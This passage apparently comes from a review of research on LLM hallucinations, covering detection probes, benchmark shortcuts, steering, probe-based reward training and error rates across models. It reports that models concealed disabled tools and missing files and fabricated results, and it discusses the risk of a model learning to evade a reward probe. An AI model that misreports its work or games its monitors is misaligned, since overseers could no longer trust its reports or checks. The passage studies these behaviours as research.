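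Two other checks are less closely tied to the labelling. The first is the length of the subject's vector, which was about the same for associated errors and correct answers, but about 5 per cent shorter for unassociated errors in layers 10 to 15. The second is the subject's page views, which do not come from the model. Among the least-viewed subjects, 94 per cent of answers were unassociated errors, 1 per cent were associated errors and 5 per cent were correct. Among the most-viewed, 34 per cent were unassociated errors, 14 per cent were associated errors and 52 per cent were correct.

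Familiarity therefore explains much of what these probes detect, but probably not all of it. The best score for associated errors was 0.69 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), well above guessing. The probes also seem to have used activations from before the model wrote its answer, whereas Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the answer itself. Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked right answers above wrong ones to the same question, even though the subject was equally familiar in both cases.

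The overlap between associated errors and correct answers also makes it hard to train a model to refuse questions it would get wrong. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors, while still answering 1,000 it had answered correctly. The model then refused 82 per cent of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28 per cent of those that had produced associated errors. This was slightly below the 29.5 per cent of correctly answered questions that it wrongly refused. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33 per cent of new questions that had produced such errors.

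### How one score hides two kinds of error

AUROC is an average over pairs of a false and a correct answer. If q is the share of errors that are associated, a detector's overall score is therefore

AUROC = (1 − q) × AUROC(unassociated) + q × AUROC(associated)

A detector that scores 0.9 on unassociated errors and 0.6 on associated ones would score 0.85 overall on LLaMA's answers, where 16 per cent of errors are associated. Among the most-viewed subjects, 14 of every 48 errors were associated, or 29 per cent, and the overall score would be 0.81. The share of errors that the detector can barely recognise nearly doubles, but the overall score falls by only 0.04.

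Even among the most-viewed subjects, unassociated errors were more than twice as common as associated ones, so the detector would still be useful there. But the 0.81 alone does not show that the detector does little better than guessing on nearly a third of the errors. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds separately. Such a breakdown can be informative for other tasks too. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that a probe on reasoning traces failed to detect errors classed as capability gaps more often than those classed as near misses.

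### Near-perfect scores on prewritten answers

Some studies report much higher scores than these. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.997 to 0.998 on HaluEval-QA for linear probes trained on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Each item in this benchmark has a passage, a question, a right answer and a false answer that another language model wrote in advance. The model under test reads these answers instead of writing its own.

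Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) found in *FlashAttention with Statistics* that the right answers in HaluEval are mostly short names and the false ones long sentences. Counting words, without a language model, distinguished right from false answers with an AUROC of 0.970 on 10,000 HaluEval answers. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) reports that the false answers also tend to share more words with the passage. A probe could reach a very high score from such cues without any information about truth.

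Another of Aiersilan's results suggests the same thing. In the first layer, the last token of a false answer spread its attention more widely than that of a right one, and this difference alone gave an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. Aiersilan attributes it to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But answer length could also explain it, because the last token of a longer answer has more nearby words to attend to. The effect did not carry over to the other datasets, but they have no passage, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

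Aiersilan's probes scored 0.998 to 1.000 on a synthetic benchmark. Length cannot explain these scores, because the true and false versions of each statement differ only in the key word, such as "Paris" or "Berlin". However, the benchmark draws its 400 items from only 78 facts, so many facts must appear more than once, probably in both the training and the test data. The probes' scores of 0.904 to 0.915 on TruthfulQA, whose false answers imitate common human errors, are more convincing. Aiersilan did not test whether a probe trained on one dataset works on another.

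The same protocol is why sampling-based methods did no better than guessing in this study, with AUROCs of at most 0.541. These methods generate new answers from the question and never use the prewritten one, so they give the right and wrong answers to a question much the same score.

Volodichev and colleagues removed the length cue by keeping equal numbers of correct and false answers at each length, which left 1,108 of the 10,000 and reduced the AUROC of the word count to 0.500. On a larger benchmark that includes these answers, a classifier based on the answer's words alone scored 0.663 after this filtering. Detectors that used a model's activations scored more than 0.1 higher, so the activations contained more than style. These detectors judged whether a supplied passage supports an answer, which is a different task from recalling facts. *CHORD* (2026) avoids the problem by having the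 model answer HaluEval's questions itself, without seeing the prewritten false answer.

Length can also affect the results when models write their own answers. Many studies label an answer as false if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, is too low, usually below 0.3. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", one word in six matches and the score is 0.29, so the correct answer counts as a hallucination. A detector that responds to long answers then looks more accurate than it is.

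*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared such labels with labels from a language model judge, which agreed much better with human ratings. For Mistral 7B on questions from Google searches, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584 with the judge's labels, and that of semantic entropy fell from 0.836 to 0.729. Simple measures of answer length did about as well as some more complex detectors.

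### What the question gives away

A classifier can also predict errors from the question alone. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) trained a classifier on the output of a small text encoder to predict which questions LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. The encoder has only 22.7 million weights, so it is unlikely to store many facts. Without any access to LLaMA, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets.

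Some topics are harder for a model than others, and yes-or-no questions are easier to get right by guessing. Labels can also be incomplete. One dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so the answer "mathematics" would be marked wrong. A classifier can learn that answers to this type of question are often marked wrong.

To reduce these shortcuts, Seo and colleagues rearranged the ParaRel dataset so that the training and test questions covered different topics. The small encoder's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58, and the AUROC of a probe on LLaMA's activations fell from 0.89 to 0.70. Much of the probe's original score had therefore come from recognising topics, but its lead over the encoder roughly doubled.

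Seo and colleagues treat this difference as the contribution of the model's self-awareness. The difference is only a rough measure, because gains in AUROC are not additive. A signal that raises an AUROC from 0.58 to 0.70 might raise one of 0.83 by much less, because fewer mistakes are left to correct. The wider gap on new topics is still evidence that activations contain information about the model as well as the question, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found for birth years.

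### Transfer between datasets

If a probe detects truth, it should also work on sets of questions it wasn't trained on. The hallucination neurons that Vaddi and Vaddi tested failed to transfer across very different tasks. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used four datasets that are more alike, since all contain medical questions. They trained probes on four models and report AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86.

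Those scores combine the four datasets, which have very different error rates. Meditron 7B, for example, was wrong on 74 per cent of the questions from one dataset and 5 per cent of those from another. A probe can therefore score well by recognising which dataset a question comes from. To see how much this could matter, imagine a detector that ignores the question and gives every answer the error rate of its dataset. From the published counts, one can calculate the AUROC that it would reach. The last two columns of the table average the results of probes trained on a single dataset:

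| Model | All datasets, probe | All datasets, error rate only | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

Recognising the dataset could explain almost all of the probe score for PMC-LLaMA, whose probes did no better than guessing on other datasets. The strongest evidence of a signal shared across datasets comes from Llama 3.1, the only general-purpose model and by far the most accurate. A probe trained on its answers to one set of medical exam questions scored 0.76 on another set, and a probe trained on the second set scored 0.82 on the first. Transfer from the exam questions to questions about research abstracts was less reliable, with scores from 0.61 to 0.86.

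Probes transfer better when only the prompt changes. *HACK* (2025) used several kinds of prompt to make models give wrong answers despite having the relevant knowledge. A probe trained with one kind of prompt lost less than 5 per cent of its performance on the others. However, the questions for Llama 3.1 8B all came from TriviaQA, so this did not test transfer to new kinds of question.

### Probes and output confidence

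A model's output probabilities are available without training a probe, so a probe is only worth training if it does better or can be used earlier. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared the two in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion weights, using 500 trivia questions. Confidence, measured as the probability of the answer adjusted for its length, beat the probe in the five largest models. In Qwen2.5 7B, for example, confidence had an AUROC of 0.752 and the probe 0.671. The largest gap in the detailed results is 0.101, for Pythia 6.9B, although the abstract gives 0.157.

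Obeso and colleagues found the opposite for long answers, where a linear probe clearly beat perplexity. They had far more training data, while Roy and colleagues had one short answer to each of 500 questions and used only the first few positions of each response. Roy and colleagues therefore showed that a probe trained on little data can be worse than a method that needs no training, but not that activations contain less information than output probabilities.

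Confidence also did better than the probe when Seo and colleagues changed the topics in ParaRel, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.70. They asked the model to answer in one word so that the probability of the first token would reflect the whole answer. On a dataset of longer explanations, the probe did better, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.62 for confidence.

In the medical study, confidence was a less dependable baseline. Its AUROC was 0.76 for Llama 3.1 but 0.27 for PMC-LLaMA, so PMC-LLaMA usually gave false answers a higher probability than correct ones. The different datasets may explain this too, since question format affects both how likely a model is to be wrong and how much probability it assigns to the next token.

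In these comparisons, probes beat output confidence by a wide margin on long answers, so they probably measure more than that confidence. A probe can also flag a question before the model starts to answer, which output probabilities cannot do. But a developer with short answers and few labelled examples may do better with output probabilities.

### Steering toward correct answers

If false answers lie in one direction from correct ones, adding the opposite direction might make a model more accurate. However, the added direction is the same for every question, so it cannot supply a specific fact, such as that the capital of Australia is Canberra. At best it could change how the model uses facts it has already stored, for example by weakening a common association that competes with the right answer.

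Roy and colleagues calculated the direction from the average activations for false and correct answers. They added it at one layer, just before the model began its answer, at six strengths in either direction. In all seven models, this corrected none of the false answers.

Roy and colleagues report that the result stayed at exactly zero even when they sampled answers at random instead of always taking the most likely token. This is surprising because sampling alone should occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one, particularly in a model that already answers most questions correctly. The result may therefore reflect a problem with the intervention or its scoring, and the experiment is worth repeating with a random direction as a control.

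Vankadaru and colleagues did include such controls. They tested 16 combinations of model and dataset, steering with the neurons most associated with false answers, the main direction of variation in the activations, and the difference between the average activations for false and correct answers. Changing the selected neurons moved the model's output by 0.012 on their scale, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from just below zero to 0.0096. Stronger steering did not make correct answers more likely, and none of the 16 comparisons was statistically significant.

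Some of those tests were too small to detect a modest effect, because one dataset had fewer than 50 false answers to correct in several models. The probes' shortcuts could also explain part of the failure. If a direction mainly separates one dataset from another, there is no reason to expect moving along it to improve an answer.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) had more success in an earlier study. They developed inference-time intervention, which shifts activations toward a direction associated with true statements while the model writes. According to Roy and colleagues, this improved accuracy on TruthfulQA. That benchmark favours the method because it asks about popular misconceptions. A model has often learned both the misconception and the correct answer from its training text, so a general push toward accurate statements could change which one it gives. Most trivia questions do not involve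 a choice between a myth and a fact.

The positive and negative results therefore do not contradict each other. The experiments used different interventions as well as different questions, and Roy and colleagues leave open whether steering at several layers or positions would work better. Influencing whether a model answers is easier than supplying the fact it needs. Other experiments have changed whether a model declines or complies by using directions for unfamiliar names and neurons associated with hallucination.

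### Training a model with probe scores

A probe can also help correct answers without steering, if a developer uses its score to decide which answers to check or reward. In *Features as Rewards*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire did this with Gemma 3 12B. When a probe flagged a name, date or other claim in a long answer, the system prompted the model in a separate context to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and the researchers used these scores as part of the reward in reinforcement learning (training that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely).

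The full system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of this reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors unaided, and 13 came from resolving errors the probe had flagged. The remaining 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made later claims more accurate. The model also made about 7 per cent fewer claims when its corrections were inserted, which may account for a little of the reduction.

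With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, the original model reduced hallucinations about as much as the trained model did without insertions (31 per cent). Much of the benefit therefore came from flagging a claim and asking the model to look at it again. Of every 100 hallucinations in the trained model's answers, the probes caught about 56. The model corrected about 12 of these, retracted 20 and handled 24 badly.

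The reward probes also provided information that the model conveyed poorly in its written output. Choosing the best of 256 attempted corrections by probe score produced a good result nearly 15 percentage points more often than asking Gemma to grade them. The researchers estimate that rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with probes, compared with $344,000 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search.

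Training a model against a probe carries a risk because the model is rewarded for a high score, not for accuracy. If the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, the model could learn to represent false claims in a way the probe does not detect. The Goodfire researchers therefore calculated rewards from a frozen copy of the original model, which read the trained model's text. Changes to the trained model's activations could then affect the reward only by changing the text. The model could still learn to write false corrections that score well when the frozen copy reads them.

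They found no sign of this in 360 training steps. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made about as many claims as before (63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. The reward probes worked equally well on the activations of the original and the trained model. But Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and judged the final results, so an error that Gemini consistently misses would not show up. The researchers also say that further training might teach a model to evade the probes.

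A probe could become less useful even if the model never learns to evade it. Suppose training removes half of a model's unassociated errors but none of its associated ones, because the probe rarely detects associated errors. Starting from LLaMA's mix of errors, the associated share would rise from 16 to 28 per cent. The probe's overall score would then fall from 0.85 to 0.82, even if it still scored 0.9 on unassociated errors and 0.6 on associated ones. *Features as Rewards* does not separate the two kinds of error, so it is unclear whether its training had this effect.

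## How far the findings carry over to hallucinations in use

Most experiments on recall used short prompts, one-word answers and open models with fewer than 15 billion weights. Someone using a chatbot in late 2026 usually gets several paragraphs from a much larger model, which may have searched the web, read a document and written out its reasoning first. Some of the findings still hold under these conditions, but long answers, documents and search also cause errors that cannot occur in a one-word test.

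### From small models to the largest ones

Outside researchers cannot patch or probe the leading closed models, so most evidence about them comes from their answers. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro often fail to recall facts they can reproduce in context. The distinction between storing a fact and retrieving it therefore seems to hold in larger models. Their tests don't show which layers or heads are responsible for recall, and such details can change with model size. Chughtai and colleagues found that even Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B differ in where they combine the subject with the relation.

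The closest look inside a commercial model is the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues. They used attribution graphs, diagrams of the features that lead to one output token, and got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published, such as the false citation for Karpathy, come from that quarter. The other prompts might involve the same mechanisms in a form the method misses, or different mechanisms. Each graph also covers a single token, so explaining a 300-token answer would take 300 graphs and some way to connect them.

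### Error rates in late 2026

Scores on factual questions mix two abilities, recalling the answer and declining when recall fails. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a benchmark that measures them separately. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

It therefore covers only the questions the model did not get right. The benchmark also has a net score from −100 to 100, which subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. A model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0.

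Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the hallucination rate at 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, gives 50 per cent for the previous Astra, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 8 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The lowest rate in a slightly earlier ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, was 4 per cent, for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent.

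The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and declined questions, so a rate of 59 per cent does not mean that 59 per cent of the answers are false. The rate can rise even when a model makes no more errors than before. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 30. Its rate is 20/50, or 40 per cent. If its successor correctly answers 15 of the questions the first model declined and still gets 20 wrong, the rate rises to 20/35, or 57 per cent. Some of Astra's increase could have come about this way.

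The net score helps to separate the two effects. If it is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the published figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, got about 59 of every 100 questions right and 5 wrong. Claude Fable 5.1, with a net score of 46, got about 68 right and 22 wrong. Fable recalled more facts, but about a quarter of its answers marked right or wrong were wrong, compared with 7 per cent for Carbon.

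This is good evidence that knowing facts and declining at the right time are separate abilities in the largest models too. It also limits what one can infer from the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that declines by default. By the same calculation, Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on about 70 per cent of the questions it did not answer correctly. If it has a similar circuit, something overrides that circuit on most of these questions.

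Training can also move a model along this trade-off. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines closed-book questions (those it must answer without looking anything up) less often than Mythos 5. The newer model gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. This pattern would follow if it needs less confidence to answer but is no better at telling which of its answers are right.

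These questions are much harder than ordinary ones, and the current version of the benchmark leaves out those that most models had come to answer correctly. In November 2025, the best models scored slightly above 0 on the original version (Artificial Analysis, 2025), so Carbon's 54 on the harder version is a large improvement. Familiarity with the published questions probably explains little of this improvement, because net scores on public and private questions correlated at 0.991 across 86 models and differed by an average of 0.2 points.

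Developers' own figures are closer to ordinary use but harder to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged error. OpenAI warns that error rates in this test are much higher than in normal traffic. The selection may also favour the new model, because if some of the flagged errors were GPT-5.6 Sol's, a later model could do better on those conversations without being more accurate overall. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

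### Answers that use search

A model with a search tool can copy an answer from a web page, so the account of recall covers less of what it does. The most informative figures are for older models. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares four models on prompts from real use:

| Model | Incorrect claims (%) | Answers with a major incorrect claim (%) | Correct claims per answer |
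|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 20.6 | 6.8 |

The 4.5 per cent here is a share of all the claims in everyday answers, while the 59 per cent above is a share of the difficult questions that a model failed, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The table also omits results for the same models without search, so it cannot show how much searching helped.

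There is little other evidence on that point. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search tools improved results on a benchmark that Google designed and a Google model topped. Catenaa's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3 Targets AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.3 Instant. Compared with an earlier model, it made 26.8 per cent fewer errors with web search and 19.7 per cent fewer without it. These figures don't show how its error rate with search compares with its error rate without it.

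Search also makes a new kind of false answer possible, in which the model misreports what it did. OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally need a search, disabled the search tool and counted how often the final message didn't mention this. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The next release reversed part of this improvement. According to 极客公园, OpenAI's own tests show that GPT-6.2 Astra made things up in 23.00 per cent of such cases when called through the API (the interface for developers), up from 7.58 per cent. It also concealed obstacles such as missing files in 22.28 per cent of cases, about twice as often as its predecessor.

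The facts in such an answer may come from the weights and may even be true. The answer misleads the user about where the facts came from, which can happen even when enrichment and extraction both work.

### Errors against supplied text

When a model answers from a document, successful recall can cause an error. Suppose a table from a new survey lists a height for Mount Cook that differs by a few metres from the older figure. A model that has stored the older figure may write it anyway. It has recognised the name, enriched the name's vector and extracted the right attribute, so a detector that responds to familiarity would not flag the answer, even though it contradicts the table.

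Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, looked for the causes of such errors in questions about graphs and tables. A model receives these as a sequence of tokens, so a row or a link between two names becomes a stretch of text. They report two patterns in answers that go wrong even though the input contains enough information:

- Attention concentrates on structural cues that offer a shortcut, and does not spread over the whole input.
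- The MLP layers fail to represent the supplied facts properly, and the model falls back on what it learned in training.

The second pattern consistently accompanied hallucinations, while the role of attention varied with the task. Both patterns also appeared with tables and with questions that require following several links in a graph, and Li and colleagues could use them to detect errors.

The MLP layers thus matter for answers from a supplied table as well as for recall. They supply facts in both cases, but when the answer is in a table, a fact they supply can displace the correct one. A consistent correlation does not show which happens first, however. The MLP layers might fail and leave a gap that stored knowledge then fills, or a strong stored association might overwrite a table entry that the model had represented correctly. Comparing answers from tables about real people with answers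 from the same tables under invented names, for which the model has no stored facts, could test this.

Text supplied in the prompt sometimes overrides what the model learned in training. When Hernandez and colleagues stated a falsehood twice in the prompt, GPT-J repeated it almost every time, although the true answer could often still be read from the model's internal state at the subject's name. In the additive account, the text and the weights each raise the score of a candidate answer, and either candidate can end up with the higher score. The outcome depends on how often the text repeats the claim, how well the model has learned the competing fact and how directly the question points to the relevant passage. Nobody has turned this into a rule that predicts which source will determine the answer for a given document.

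A model can also answer wrongly when its weights hold no strong competing answer. Llama 2 7B still got about a fifth of its trivia questions wrong when Kossen and colleagues gave it passages containing the answers. It had also failed most of those questions without the passages, so it probably had little stored knowledge about many of them. A model can be bad at the separate skill of grounding its answer in the text.

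Tests of professional work have begun to count such errors separately. In a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey, judges check each piece of work against the source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

### How one false statement leads to others

A model processes its own earlier words the same way it processes the user's. If it begins a biography of Michael Batkin by calling him a pickleball player, "pickleball" becomes part of the input for every later token, and attention heads can copy from it. The most likely continuations are then about tournaments, partners and rankings, because text that calls someone a pickleball player seldom goes on to describe a different career. The model has no facts about Batkin's tournaments, partners or rankings, so any details it gives are further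 guesses based on the first.

The best evidence that early errors in an answer lead to later ones is Goodfire's finding that Gemma 3 12B made more accurate later claims when corrections were already in the text. The corrections may have helped by removing false premises, or any visible correction may make later claims more accurate, whatever the correction is about. Correcting an unrelated statement as a control would help to tell these explanations apart.

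False claims would cluster even if none of them led to another, because a model that knows nothing about Batkin will get his sport, his birthplace and his age wrong independently. To measure the effect of the first error alone, researchers would need to begin the model's answer to the same question with a true sentence in one run and a false one in the other, then compare only the claims that follow.

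Clustering affects how to read error rates. In the table above, gpt-5-thinking's answers contain about 7.5 claims each. If 4.5 per cent of claims were false and errors were independent, about 29 per cent of answers would contain at least one error. If errors cluster, fewer answers contain any, but those that do have a much higher error rate than the average.

### What thinking adds and removes

Calderon and colleagues found that thinking before answering recovers many facts that a model has stored but cannot recall directly. Before the user sees an answer, the model can also write a guess and drop it if it conflicts with something else the model has recalled.

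The reasoning is also text, so an invented fact in it can lead to a false final answer, just as an early error can in a long answer. A lot of reasoning does not stop a model from guessing either, since GPT-6.2's rates of 59 and 55 per cent come from its highest effort setting. On ChatGPT traffic, o3, which reasons before it answers, made about as many false claims as GPT-4o, which does not. Other changes in training must therefore explain part of the much lower figure for gpt-5-thinking.

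In OpenAI's test on flagged conversations, GPT-6 Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol was especially large at very low reasoning settings. Perhaps Astra recalls more facts directly, while Sol needs reasoning to recall them. But the same result would appear if Astra had learned to leave out claims it could not check, and the card's comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Speech and images

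*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026) repeats causal tracing on SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 trained further on a mixture of text and speech. SpiritLM receives audio as a sequence of discrete tokens. The researchers took the facts that Meng and colleagues had used for GPT-2 XL, converted them to synthetic speech, and kept those the model could complete. To corrupt the subject of a fact, they first had to locate it in the audio.

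With written prompts, the pattern was nearly identical to the original Llama 2's. Restoring states at the subject's tokens had strong effects, particularly in the middle MLP layers, as did restoring late states at the end of the prompt. With spoken prompts, the effects at the subject were detectable but much weaker and more spread out.

Modica and colleagues conclude that the mechanism carries over to speech only in part, and they do not settle why. The synthetic speech may be part of the reason, since an automatic transcriber got 19 per cent of the words wrong, and names are especially hard to transcribe. The method may also contribute, because a spoken name covers many more tokens than a written one, so restoring a single token brings back a smaller part of the name. Restoring the whole spoken name at once would show whether the model really processes the fact differently in speech.

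For images, the evidence is about detecting hallucinations. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks as probes on eight open models that answer questions about pictures, using 10,000 questions from six benchmarks. The probes read each model's activations before it wrote anything. At the last token of the question, the AUROC was about 0.90 or higher for seven of the eight models. For FastVLM, it was 0.61 there and 0.70 at the last image token.

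The usual doubts about what a probe has learned apply here too. Two thirds of the questions have yes-or-no answers, and the researchers split the combined set at random, so a probe could improve its score by recognising the benchmark or the type of question. Consistent with this concern, a probe on Qwen2.5-VL still reached 0.79 using only the image features, before the model had combined them with the question. Those features contain no information about the question, so the probe must have used some property of the picture, such as its difficulty or the collection it came from.

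Many of these errors also differ from failed recall. A model that describes an object that isn't in the picture makes the same kind of mistake as one that contradicts a table. Kogilathota and colleagues mention a similar cause, in which expectations learned from text outweigh the input.

### Detectors in products

A probe needs a model's activations, which customers of a closed model do not receive, so only the developer could run one on such a model. It would add almost no computation to producing an answer. Kogilathota and colleagues suggest using a probe's score to decline a risky question early or pass it to another model. Their probes, like those of Obeso and colleagues and of Goodfire, ran on open models in research settings.

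The hallucination section of OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports scores for finished answers and does not mention a detector of this kind. OpenAI runs a monitor on all external use of Astra that involves tools, but its purpose is to catch misaligned actions. The monitor for internal use covers the full record of the model's work, including its written reasoning.

Current error rates suggest that a detector of factual errors would be more useful on hard closed-book questions than on search-supported answers. This estimate assumes that the best probe of Obeso and colleagues, at the threshold where it flags 10 per cent of correct entities, would work equally well on other models and on whole claims. In search-supported answers where 4.5 per cent of claims are false, only about a quarter of the claims the probe flagged would be false. On hard closed-book questions, where Claude Fable 5.1 gave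 22 wrong answers for every 68 right ones, about 70 per cent of the answers the probe flagged would be wrong.
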